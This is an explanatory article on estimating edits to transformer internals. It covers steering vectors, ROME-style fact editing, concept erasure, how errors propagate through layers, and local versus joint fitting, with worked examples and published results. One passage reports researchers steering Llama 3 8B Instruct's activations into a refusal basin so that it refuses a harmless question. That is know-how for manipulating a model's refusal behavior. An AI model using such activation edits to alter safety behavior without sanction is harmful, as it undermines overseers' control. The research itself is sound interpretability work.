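# Local versus global estimation of edits to deep network internals

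## What is an edit to a network's internals, and what makes its fit local or global?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights, which are the multipliers in those steps, are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The activations, which are the intermediate results, differ with each input. Developers who want a trained network to behave differently usually train it further or, if it is a language model, reword the prompt. They can also edit the network, which means deliberately changing its activations or weights directly. Researchers edit models to shift their tone or conduct (steering), replace a fact they have learned (model editing, or fact editing), or remove a concept or a body of knowledge (erasure).

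Fitting an edit means choosing its numerical values. Roughly, local fitting means choosing them to match a target inside the edited layer, while global fitting means choosing them to produce an effect later in the network. This distinction combines three choices that researchers can make separately, so a comparison between a "local" and a "global" method may vary several of them at once.

### The transformer and its residual stream

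Most research on such edits concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the results back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer passes its results to later layers through it.

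A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position by itself: one matrix expands the vector to a greater width, a nonlinear function acts on every entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ computes

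$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right),$$

so the stream at any depth equals the input vector plus everything the blocks have written so far. The design spares each block from having to rebuild all the useful information, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains; a block only has to contribute a small update.

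Because the stream is a sum, a vector that a researcher adds after layer 10 remains in it at layer 11 and beyond unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this. Every later block also takes the altered stream as its input, so in practice an edit made before the last layer changes what all the later blocks contribute.

### Steering, fact editing and erasure

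Suppose a developer wants a model to stop producing toxic text. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, fitted edits for this purpose from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. A simple method, which they tested as a baseline, averages the model's activations at a layer over each set of sentences and takes the difference between the two averages as a steering vector $v$. While the model generates text, the edit replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights don't change, so switching off the addition restores the original model. Other steering maps rescale each activation as well as shifting it.

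A fact edit usually goes into the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a model that places the Space Needle in Seattle and made it answer Paris. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of one MLP block as a lookup table: a key vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a value vector $v$ that carries facts about the subject comes out. ROME first averages the key for "Space Needle" over a set of texts that end with the name. It then searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes the whole network answer Paris when it takes the place of the block's normal output; a penalty term keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is from drifting. Last comes the weight change, for which a formula suffices:

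$$\hat W = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, and the method estimates it from Wikipedia. The matrix $\hat W$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. Of all matrices that do this, it changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least, measured by squared error.

Erasure can be even simpler. Suppose a single direction in the residual stream, given by the unit vector $u$, encodes whether a text's author is a man or a woman, and a developer wants the later layers to work without this information. Replacing $h$ with $h - (u^{\top}h)\,u$ sets the component along $u$ to zero for every input. A single known direction rarely captures a concept this well, so methods such as LEACE derive the projection from labeled data.

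*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition that covers both steering and concept erasure. It treats each activation as a variable with a mechanism, the rule that computes it from other variables. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a constant, and a soft intervention replaces the rule with a new one. The paper's most general operation, the "interventional," builds a new rule from the old one. Adding a steering vector $v$ is an interventional because the new rule is the old rule plus $v$.

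### Three choices behind "local" and "global"

A network with $L$ layers open to editing is a composition of functions, $o = f_{L+1} \circ f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x)$, in which $f_{L+1}$ stands for whatever remains between the last of those layers and the output $o$. Edits slot in between, so that each layer's output goes through an edit $T_\ell$ before the next layer reads it. Let $z_0 = x$, and let $z_\ell$ be the activation once layer $\ell$ and its edit have both acted. The edited network then computes

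$$z_\ell = T_\ell\big(f_\ell(z_{\ell-1})\big) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L, \qquad \text{and finally} \quad o = f_{L+1}(z_L).$$

At an unedited layer, $T_\ell$ returns its input unchanged. For a weight edit, $T_\ell \circ f_\ell$ stands for the layer with its new weights.

One choice is which of the $T_\ell$ change the activations. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports results for Linear-AcT, applied either at layer 20 only or at every layer. This steering method fits a scale and a shift for each activation so that activations from one set of texts resemble those from another. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, the all-layer version scored higher. Its fitting rule was just as local as in the single-layer version, but was applied at more layers.

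Methods also differ in where they measure the loss, the quantity that fitting minimizes. A local objective measures it at the edited layer, for instance as the distance to a target activation. A downstream objective measures it at later layers or at the output and passes gradients back to the edit. A downstream objective measured at the output is called end-to-end, and it can be used even for an edit at a single point. For example, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a control experiment that freezes the model and trains one added vector to raise the log-probability of correct final answers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, combined local and downstream losses. To make an edit at one layer imitate the effect of a steering prompt, they summed the squared differences between edited and prompted activations at that layer and all later layers. ROME is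 a hybrid of a different kind. It finds its target $v_*$ using the output of the whole network, but its formula fits the weight change only to that target, so no signal from the output corrects the change if it misses.

When an edit touches several layers, the researcher must also choose how their fits relate. Independent fitting estimates each $T_\ell$ on the unedited network, as if no other layer would change. Sequential fitting goes from the first layer to the last and fits each $T_\ell$ on the activations that the earlier edits produce. It needs one activation-gathering pass per layer instead of one in total. *TopoSteer* (2026) has a variant that adds one steering vector at a time and recomputes the activations after each addition, though it picks layers by a score rather than in order of depth. Joint fitting optimizes all the $T_\ell$ together under one loss. Heyman and Vandeputte did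 this in the all-layer version of their method, and *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) did it for speech recognition by training steering vectors at all layers on the output loss of a frozen model.

A toy case makes the differences concrete. Let each activation be a single number, and take two prompts, A and B. After layer 1, A already sits at its target and B sits 2 below. Layer 2 passes on A's deviation from target unchanged and triples B's. The only edits available are a shift $b$ after layer 1 and a shift $c$ after layer 2, each the same for both prompts. Minimizing squared error then gives:

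| How the shifts are fitted | $b$ | $c$ | Error after layer 1 | Error after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Sequentially | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Jointly, on the errors at both layers | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Jointly, on the error at layer 2 alone | 3 | −3 | 10 | 0 |

The independent fit corrects B's full shortfall at layer 2, even though the edit at layer 1 has already removed half of it. The sequential fit avoids this, but it cannot revise $b$ once layer 2 turns out to magnify B's error. Both joint fits produce a worse match at layer 1 to get a better one later. How much worse depends on where the loss sits, so choosing that location is a separate decision from choosing to fit jointly. A joint optimum can never do worse than a sequential solution on the joint loss, because the sequential solution is one of the candidates, but this guarantee covers only the prompts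 in the fit. The perfect score in the last row comes from two large shifts that cancel for A and B but may not cancel for a third prompt.

Published methods fill many of the possible combinations:

| Edit | Layers it changes | Where the loss sits | Relation between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, from Meng and colleagues | one | edited layer, with a target found through the output | none needed |
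| Trained vector in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* | one | output | none needed |
| One-layer prompt imitation, from Heyman and Vandeputte | one | edited layer and all later ones, or output | none needed |
| Linear-AcT at every layer, in *Beyond Steering Vector* | all | each edited layer | independent or sequential |
| All-layer prompt imitation, from Heyman and Vandeputte | all | all layers, or output | joint |
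| Speech steering in *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* | all | output | joint |

Researchers use these terms more loosely. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte call their all-layer objective end-to-end, although its squared-error form compares activations without using the model's answer.

"Joint" has a further meaning in fact editing, where it can refer to many facts and not to many layers. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write the task for a batch of facts at one layer as

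$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lambda \left\| \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \right\|^2 + \left\| \hat W K_E - V_E \right\|^2,$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are keys whose outputs should stay put, and $K_E$ and $V_E$ hold the keys and target values of all the new facts. One formula solves for every fact together. With a single edited layer, this worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT2-XL, 256 in Llama-2-7b and 4,096 in GPT-J. The facts compete for room in one matrix, and the solution balances them, but the objective is as local as ROME's. Gupta and colleagues make a point of separating this batch solve from the rule by which MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads an edit over several layers. Earlier work had treated the two as one method, which made it hard to say which of them deserved credit for a result.

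### How researchers judge an edit

An edit can succeed on its target prompt and still be useless, so evaluations of fact editing measure at least three things. Efficacy is success on the prompt the edit was built for, such as one asking where the Space Needle is after an edit that moves it to Paris. Generalization is success on rephrasings, such as a question about which city a visitor to the Space Needle should fly to. Specificity is leaving related facts unchanged, so other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle. Gupta and colleagues compute efficacy as the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and apply the same test to paraphrases. This test is lenient, because a model that gives Paris 2% and Seattle 1% passes even if its most likely answer is something else. In one of their tests, Meng and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top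 prediction. By this stricter standard, ROME reached 99.8% efficacy on GPT-2 XL and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the output loss reached 99.6%, so efficacy alone barely distinguishes a local solve from an end-to-end one. Many evaluations add a fluency score, which falls when the edited model starts repeating itself.

The close counterparts for steering are the effect on the target trait, the fluency of the text, and general ability. For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues counted how many continuations a classifier flagged as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and general ability by MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. All three are necessary because gibberish is seldom toxic, so a badly damaged model can still score well on toxicity. In one of their baselines, adding mean-difference vectors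 at every layer of DeepSeek-7B cut toxic continuations from 4.3% to 0.07% on one set of prompts, but it also raised perplexity from 8.5 to above 1,000 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 48% to 23%, about the level of guessing.

Steering has the added complication of a strength, $\alpha$, and a researcher who retunes it for each test can make a fragile edit look robust. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore chooses one strength on held-out calibration data and uses it in all later evaluations, including stress tests of whether the effect persists.

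*SAKE* (2025) notes that fact edits often fail when the context changes and don't carry over to logical implications. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, may still not place it in France. Rodríguez and colleagues, who proposed the jointly fitted steering method LinEAS, argue that fitting each layer separately ignores how the edits affect one another, that sequential fitting only partly fixes this, and that "this suboptimality is to blame for poor generalization." *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) restates the underlying hypothesis that an edit must be estimated globally across layers to reach its goal without damaging the model.

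Testing that diagnosis means answering two questions. Does an error made at one layer grow, shrink or turn into something else as it passes through later layers? And do local fits cause the failures on new inputs? Large downstream errors would not settle the second question, because an edit fitted to a single prompt, or to 32 sentences, might fail on new inputs even if its layers worked well together.

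## What happens to an edit's error in later layers?

Few edits produce exactly the intended change on every input. A shift that is the same for all prompts will be too large for some and too small for others, and a change to one weight matrix is a compromise among many facts. Later layers then transform the remaining error. If each layer magnified it slightly, a small error could ruin the output after thirty layers, whereas if each layer shrank it, a local fit would be nearly as good as a global one. Researchers can calculate the effect of very small errors from the network's derivatives. For larger errors, they have had to perturb trained models and measure the effect, and their results are evidence against the error growing steadily from layer to layer.

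### The first-order rule

Let $h_\ell$ be the activation that an edit should produce at layer $\ell$, and suppose it produces $h_\ell + e$ instead. Let $F$ stand for the layers between $\ell$ and some later layer $m$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(h_\ell + e) = F(h_\ell) + J e + O(\|e\|^2), \qquad J = J_m J_{m-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1}.$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. The chain rule multiplies these matrices into a single matrix $J$, so an error $e$ at layer $\ell$ becomes roughly $Je$ at layer $m$. This approximation omits a remainder that scales with the square of the error, so halving $e$ cuts the remainder to about a quarter. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use such expansions to compare steering with fine-tuning, and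 they caution that the comparison may not hold for large perturbations.

When several layers have edits, each can add an error of its own. Write $\varepsilon_k$ for the new error at layer $k$. If the edits are shifts, then to first order

$$e_m \approx \sum_{k=\ell}^{m} J_{m \leftarrow k}\, \varepsilon_k,$$

where $J_{m \leftarrow k}$ is the product of the Jacobians after layer $k$ up to layer $m$. A local objective keeps each $\varepsilon_k$ short. It takes no account of the matrices in front, or of whether the terms reinforce or cancel one another.

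An error compounds steadily only if every layer multiplies it by the same factor. At 1.1 per layer, an error grows 17-fold over thirty layers, and at 0.9 it shrinks to 4% of its original size. Real layers have no single factor, because each layer's Jacobian stretches some directions, shrinks others and rotates the result. Rotation doesn't change an error's length but can change its effect, because a later layer may barely respond to one direction and respond strongly to another.

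An error can also grow for a few layers before the network damps it. Suppose each layer halves both coordinates of an activation and then adds four times the old second coordinate to the first. An error of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(4, 0.5)$, then $(4, 0.25)$, then $(3, 0.125)$. It shrinks toward zero over many layers, but a shallow network produces its output while the error is still large.

### What the residual connection carries

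In a transformer each layer adds to the stream, so its Jacobian has the form $J_k = I + R_k$, where the identity matrix $I$ passes the error along unchanged and $R_k$ is the response of the layer's blocks. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the resulting length:

$$\|(I + R)e\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|Re\|^2 + 2\, e^{\top} R e.$$

Only the last term can be negative, so an error shrinks only if the blocks' response opposes it by enough to outweigh the middle term. A response perpendicular to the error makes it longer. If every layer's response were perpendicular to the error and 30% as long, the error would grow by about 4% per layer and by a factor of 3.6 over thirty layers.

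*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a direct test of how much of an edit travels by the identity path. The experimenters added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the intervening blocks had written in response. If those blocks had converted the edit into another form, its behavioral effect would have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at around blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. For most of the network's depth, the effect therefore depended on the original vector remaining in the residual stream.

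Later blocks respond to the deviation an edit causes and change its direction. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one steering vector at a time to improve mathematical reasoning and tracked the shift it caused in each later layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shifts for different tokens were almost uniform one layer later, with a cosine similarity to their average of at least 0.8. They varied more in subsequent layers, though the similarity stayed above 0.3. But the shift reaching a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer, so an early edit did not simply turn into the edit that the later layer would have received.

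In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact layer Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the earliest layers mostly rotate the stream, and the rotation weakens with depth as the identity part becomes dominant. They then multiplied the Jacobians from first layer to last. Of the 4,096 directions in which an error could enter, the product concentrated its effect in about seven. The count was about six for Gemma 4 E4B and 42 for OLMo 3 7B, compared with 326 for OLMo before training, so the concentration is learned. These are effective counts based on squared gains, which means that a few directions are amplified far more than the rest, not that errors in the others vanish. Fernando and Guitchounts also passed each token through the blocks without its context, so their matrices leave out the effect of an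 error on other tokens. Even so, their results make the length of an error at an early layer a poor guide to its effect on the output, because errors of equal length can be amplified by very different amounts.

### Layer normalization limits the response

Before a block reads the stream, most transformers normalize it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Adila and colleagues prove that this changes the distance between two activations $h$ and $h'$ as follows:

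$$\|\mathrm{LN}(h) - \mathrm{LN}(h')\| \le \frac{\|h - h'\|}{\min\{\mathrm{std}(h), \mathrm{std}(h')\}}.$$

An error of length 2 thus shrinks to 0.5 or less when the standard deviation is 4, but may grow to 4 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Normalization layers usually multiply each entry by a learned gain, which this version omits. A theorem in *KiteNorm* (2026) includes the gain and limits the Jacobian to the gain divided by the standard deviation. The spread of the entries matters here, not their size. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of the vector (100, 100, 100), which is large but has no spread, so a tiny error in it can change the normalized result drastically.

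The bound covers only the copy that a block reads. The stream itself still carries $e$ at full length, so the bound for a whole block has to add it back. For an MLP block with a sigmoid gate and unchanged weights, the result from Adila and colleagues reduces to

$$\|y(h) - y(h')\| \le \|e\| \left[ 1 + \frac{\|W_d\| \|W_u\|}{s} \left( \frac{\sqrt{n}}{4} \|W_g\| + 1 \right) \right],$$

where $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are the block's three weight matrices, $n$ is the width of the stream and $s$ is the smaller standard deviation. With a width of 4,096 and everything else set to 1, the factor in brackets is 18, and ten such blocks would permit growth of more than three trillion times. A guarantee this loose predicts nothing about a real edit. Nor can it reveal shrinkage, since the factor never falls below 1.

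Normalization has a more useful consequence for very large errors. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final state of a steered model as

$$h_L(\alpha) = h_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha),$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength and $R(\alpha)$ the sum of everything that later blocks write. Because those blocks read normalized inputs, every entry of $R(\alpha)$ stays below a fixed limit however large $\alpha$ becomes. The first-order rule would have the blocks' response grow in proportion to $\alpha$ forever. It levels off instead, and a very strong edit reaches the end of the network as little more than $\alpha v$. Runaway growth is impossible in this regime, but the edit can still wreck the output: the last normalization divides by something close to $\alpha$, so whatever was specific to the prompt all but vanishes.

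### Double counting

The simplest failure of local fitting needs no growth at all. Take a single-number activation whose mean after layer 1 is 0 for source texts and 1 for target texts, and let layer 2 multiply by 0.8. After layer 2 the means are 0 and 0.8. Independent fitting reads off the gap at each layer and chooses shifts of 1 and 0.8. The edited network then computes

$$(0 + 1) \times 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6,$$

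twice the intended 0.8. Sequential fitting also starts with a shift of 1. It then runs the edited network, finds the layer-2 mean already at 0.8 and adds nothing. The result is exact, so joint fitting has nothing left to improve.

The second shift corrects a gap that the first has already closed, much as in the earlier example with prompts A and B. Editing more layers makes the overshoot worse. If each layer's gap is just the previous gap passed forward, every shift reaches the last edited layer as a full-sized correction, so editing $n$ layers produces $n$ times the wanted change. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which adds feedback control to steering, gives this as the reason for estimating vectors one layer after another.

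Double counting occurs only if the shift arriving from earlier layers points the same way as the shift added at the next layer. Mean-difference vectors roughly meet this condition when a layer is close to linear between the two sets of texts, because the later difference is then the layer's Jacobian times the earlier one. Sinii and colleagues instead trained each vector separately on the output, and the arriving shift was almost perpendicular to the local one. Stacking their vectors would not cause this double counting, though it might cause other problems.

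### When the edit cannot reach its target

Sequential fitting works in the double-counting example because a shift can close the gap at layer 1 completely. Now suppose an activation has two coordinates and needs to move by $(1, 0)$, but the only available edit is $t(1, 1)$, which moves both coordinates equally. The next layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 4.

A local fit minimizes $(t-1)^2 + t^2$, which gives $t = 1/2$. The error at the edited layer is then $(-1/2, 1/2)$, which the next layer turns into $(-1/2, 2)$, with a squared length of 4.25. With no edit, the squared error is 1 at both layers, so the local fit halves it at the edited layer but more than quadruples it one layer later. A downstream-aware fit instead minimizes $(t-1)^2 + 16t^2$, which gives $t = 1/17$ and leaves a squared error of 0.94 after the next layer, barely better than no edit.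 Accounting for the next layer mainly prevents harm in this example, because it can't add a direction that the edit lacks.

A second edit changes the picture. Let the next layer's output receive a shift $s(1, 1)$, with the same restriction:

| Fit | $t$ | $s$ | Squared error after the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local, first layer only | 1/2 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Downstream-aware, first layer only | 1/17 | 0 | 0.94 |
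| Local, second layer only | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Sequential, each layer local | 1/2 | −3/4 | 3.125 |
| Joint, on the final error | −1/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

Sequential fitting takes the first edit's error into account when fitting the second, but it can only compensate for that error, and the result is worse than leaving the first layer unedited. The joint fit first moves the activation in the wrong direction, with $t = -1/3$. No loss measured at the first layer alone would select this value, but it allows two inexact edits to combine into an exact one.

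Like the canceling shifts for prompts A and B, the exact result may not carry over to a new prompt. If the layer multiplies that prompt's second coordinate by $g$ instead of 4, the joint solution leaves a squared error of $(4-g)^2/9$, which is better than making no edit only if $g$ is between 1 and 7.

In general, a local objective minimizes $e^{\top}e$, while a downstream one minimizes $e^{\top} J^{\top} J e$ to first order. They choose the same edit if an edit can remove the error completely, or if $J$ stretches all directions equally. Fernando and Guitchounts found very unequal stretching. Even in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where distortion was lowest, the strongest gain was 100 to 1,000 times the weakest, which makes a ratio of 4 mild by comparison. The same weighting applies to a fact edit that passes through several layers to reach its target activation.

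### Layers that correct errors

These calculations show that a small error can grow. Whether it usually does depends on how the blocks respond, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that trained layers counteract changes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the previous layer, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they altered the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. It canceled changes in some directions one for one, which in the notation above means $Re = -e$, and reinforced changes in a smaller set of directions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering often needs very large vectors. They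 did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the family that includes the model Meng and colleagues used to test ROME, so steering results from newer models may not carry over to older fact-editing experiments.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked which errors the layers absorb. They rotated activations at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured the change near the end of the network. Rotations had little effect below a threshold. This threshold was lower along directions that separate two concepts, such as male and female, than along mixtures of two such directions. The pattern held in six models, but the difference was modest. The typical fitted exponent of 2.3 implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. Steering vectors are often built from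 differences between concepts, so the layers may absorb stray components of an edit slightly more readily than the part that carries its meaning.

The broadest study so far is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), which covered four models: two versions of Llama, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle through an activation $x$, centered on the origin so that all activations on it had the same length, and passed it through one or more layers. At each angle $\theta$, they measured how fast the output moved as the input moved around the circle. By the first-order rule, this speed is $\|J\,\dot\gamma(\theta)\|$, where $\dot\gamma(\theta)$ is the direction of travel along the circle. The layers squeeze neighboring activations together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

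Activations from real text sat in low-speed regions, or basins, and speed peaked about 90 degrees away on either side. A circle through two such activations usually crossed a ridge of high speed between them. The researchers also made artificial activations, for example by shuffling each coordinate's values across real activations or by sampling from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Pairs of these tended to share one basin, with no ridge between them. Ridge height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.94 to almost 1, where 0.5 is guessing. So the layers compress small deviations around a real activation but keep different real activations apart.

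The lengths of artificial activations at first changed unusually from layer to layer, often shrinking where real activations grow. After more layers, the changes came to resemble those of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the network moves artificial activations towards regions where activations from ordinary text lie. Even vectors pointing in random directions entered a basin almost at once.

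This kind of correction pulls an activation toward typical activations, which may not be where the edit was aimed. If an edit lands slightly off target but within the target's basin, later layers should reduce the error. If it doesn't cross the ridge into that basin, they should help undo the edit.

### What happens when steering crosses a ridge

Finlayson and colleagues tested this reading on refusal. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests often showed two basins, one containing activations from refusals and the other activations from compliant answers. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. After this single large error at one position, the model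 settled into a different but ordinary pattern of behavior, and the error neither faded nor grew without limit.

A larger test used language. The researchers took the difference between average English and Chinese activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to activations from English text. If crossing the ridge is what counts, the right strength should differ between inputs, and the bottom of the neighboring basin should be a good place to land. They compared this adaptive rule with the raw difference vector, with one strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and with an oracle that picked the best strength for each input after seeing the results:

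| Strength | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text | Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language. The adaptive rule did best everywhere, and it gained more on web text, which the tuning had not covered. On web text it closed about 37% of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the oracle, but on Wikipedia it closed only 9%. The basins clearly contain some information about where to steer, though ordinary tuning captured most of the improvement. The test also looked only at the script of the next token, which is little evidence of whether a longer text would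 make sense. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory.

### Steering that leaves the usual region

Strong steering does degrade text, and an account of error correction has to leave room for that. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the assumption that activations for inputs a model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the activation manifold. They further assume that later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it lies from this surface. An edit $h + m\,\Delta h$ then has two effects as its strength $m$ grows. It moves the model's preference towards the target concept, and it lowers a validity factor $D(m)$, which is close to 1 near the surface and falls with distance. Their formulas for the log-odds are

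$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D'(m) + b'.$$

Utility here is the total probability the model gives to a matched pair of acceptable answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite. Preference compares the two answers with each other.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors and of two kinds of weight update in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In each case, preference rose nearly linearly at small strengths, then bent and flattened. Utility peaked around zero strength and declined on both sides before leveling off. The formulas fitted most of these curves with $R^2$ above 0.95.

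The decline is solid evidence that stronger edits do more damage, but the explanation for it is less certain. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, because $D(m)$ takes separate values for positive and negative strengths, and a formula that flexible can fit many smooth curves. The fits also don't use any measured distance to the manifold. Finally, utility counts only the two prepared answers, so it would fall if the model moved to other sensible wordings.

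### When each account should hold

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the experiments changed activations in different ways. Finlayson and colleagues rotated the activation vector in their circular probes without changing its length, because later blocks added a nearly constant amount to very long vectors, $f(x) \approx x + c$. This happens because normalization makes a block's response level off. Xu and colleagues added ever larger multiples of one direction, which eventually lengthens the activation as well as changing its direction. A block whose response has leveled off can't remove a vector that keeps growing, so the residual connection carries what remains to the output.

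Later layers should therefore correct an error that is small relative to the activation, or one that leaves the activation near a region that real text occupies. Once the added vector dominates the residual stream, degradation should take over. Successful steering probably requires an edit strong enough to move the activation into a neighboring basin but not past it. The formula of Xu and colleagues allows for something similar, since the steered line may meet the manifold again at a nonzero strength. That crossing point will differ between inputs, so a fixed shift can fail on new prompts even at a single layer, with no other edits to interfere.

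When a network is edited at many layers, correction by later layers reduces the overshoot from double counting. In the earlier example, layer 2 passes on 0.8 of a natural difference. If it passes on only 0.3 of an artificial shift because it corrects part of the shift as an error, independent fitting reaches 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, an overshoot of 0.3 instead of 0.8. If layer 2 removed the artificial shift entirely, the independent fit would be exactly right. Sequential fitting adapts in either case because it measures what reaches each layer before adding an edit there. How badly independent fits overshoot in a real model therefore depends on how much of each edit the next layers undo, and none of these perturbation studies measured that for a network with edits at every layer.

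## How are steering maps fitted layer by layer, and how are they fitted jointly?

Steering experiments edit networks at every layer, and several compare independent, sequential and joint fits on the same models. Most use simple maps that either shift each activation or rescale and then shift it. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the shifts and scales, and the local ones need no gradients through the network.

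### Fitting one layer at a time

A neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, has values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on source texts, such as toxic sentences, and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ on target texts, such as non-toxic ones. The difference-in-means shift for this neuron is $m_b - m_a$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the averages of the source and target values. Activation addition (ActAdd) computes its shift from a single pair of contrasting prompts, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over a dataset of pairs. Adding the difference-in-means shift to the source values makes their average equal the target average but doesn't change their spread.

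Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to tell source activations from target activations, then pushes activations perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, toward the target side. This direction can differ from the difference in means, because the classifier gives less weight to neurons that vary a lot. Suppose the source and target means differ by 1 in each of two neurons, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 4 in both sets. If the activations are normally distributed, the best boundary is perpendicular to $(1, 1/4)$, so a push that closes the gap in the first neuron closes only a quarter of it in the second.

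The classifier also doesn't determine how far to shift the activations, so researchers have to tune the strength. When Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, used ITI to reduce toxicity, the best strength was 8 in Gemma2-2B and 3 in Llama3-8B.

Their own method, Linear-AcT, fits a scale $\omega$ as well as a shift $\beta$ for every neuron. Toxic and non-toxic sentences don't come in pairs, so the method makes pairs by sorting both sets of values and matching lowest with lowest and highest with highest. For squared distances, this is the cheapest way to move one set of numbers onto another. Writing $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ for the sorted values, least squares gives

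$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega\, m_a.$$

If the source values are 0, 2 and 4 and the target values are 5, 6 and 7, then $\omega = 4/8 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, and the map sends the source values exactly to 5, 6 and 7. The difference in means would add 4 to each and produce 4, 6 and 8, which has the right average but twice the right spread. (The published formula divides by the target's squared deviations instead, apparently a slip. In this example it would double the spread instead of halving it.)

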